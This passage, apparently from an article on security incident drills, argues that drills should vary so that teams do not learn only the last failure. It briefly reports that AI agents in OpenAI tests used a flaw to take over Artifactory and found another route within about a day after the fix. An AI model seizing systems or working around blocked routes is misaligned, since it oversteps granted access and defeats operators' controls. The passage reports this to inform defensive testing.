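But people can learn a drill too, especially if it always repeats the original failure. In early July, OpenAI's engineers fixed the flaw that agents had used to take over Artifactory. The fix blocked that route, but the agents found another within about a day of the tests resuming. A company that retests only the failure from its last exercise could get the same false reassurance, so each drill should change something important, such as the type of key, the system that holds it or the day of the week. Some decisions can't be drilled this way. No company will send its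 customers a false breach notice to see whether the lawyer approves it in time, so for those decisions a discussion around a table is still the most realistic practice.
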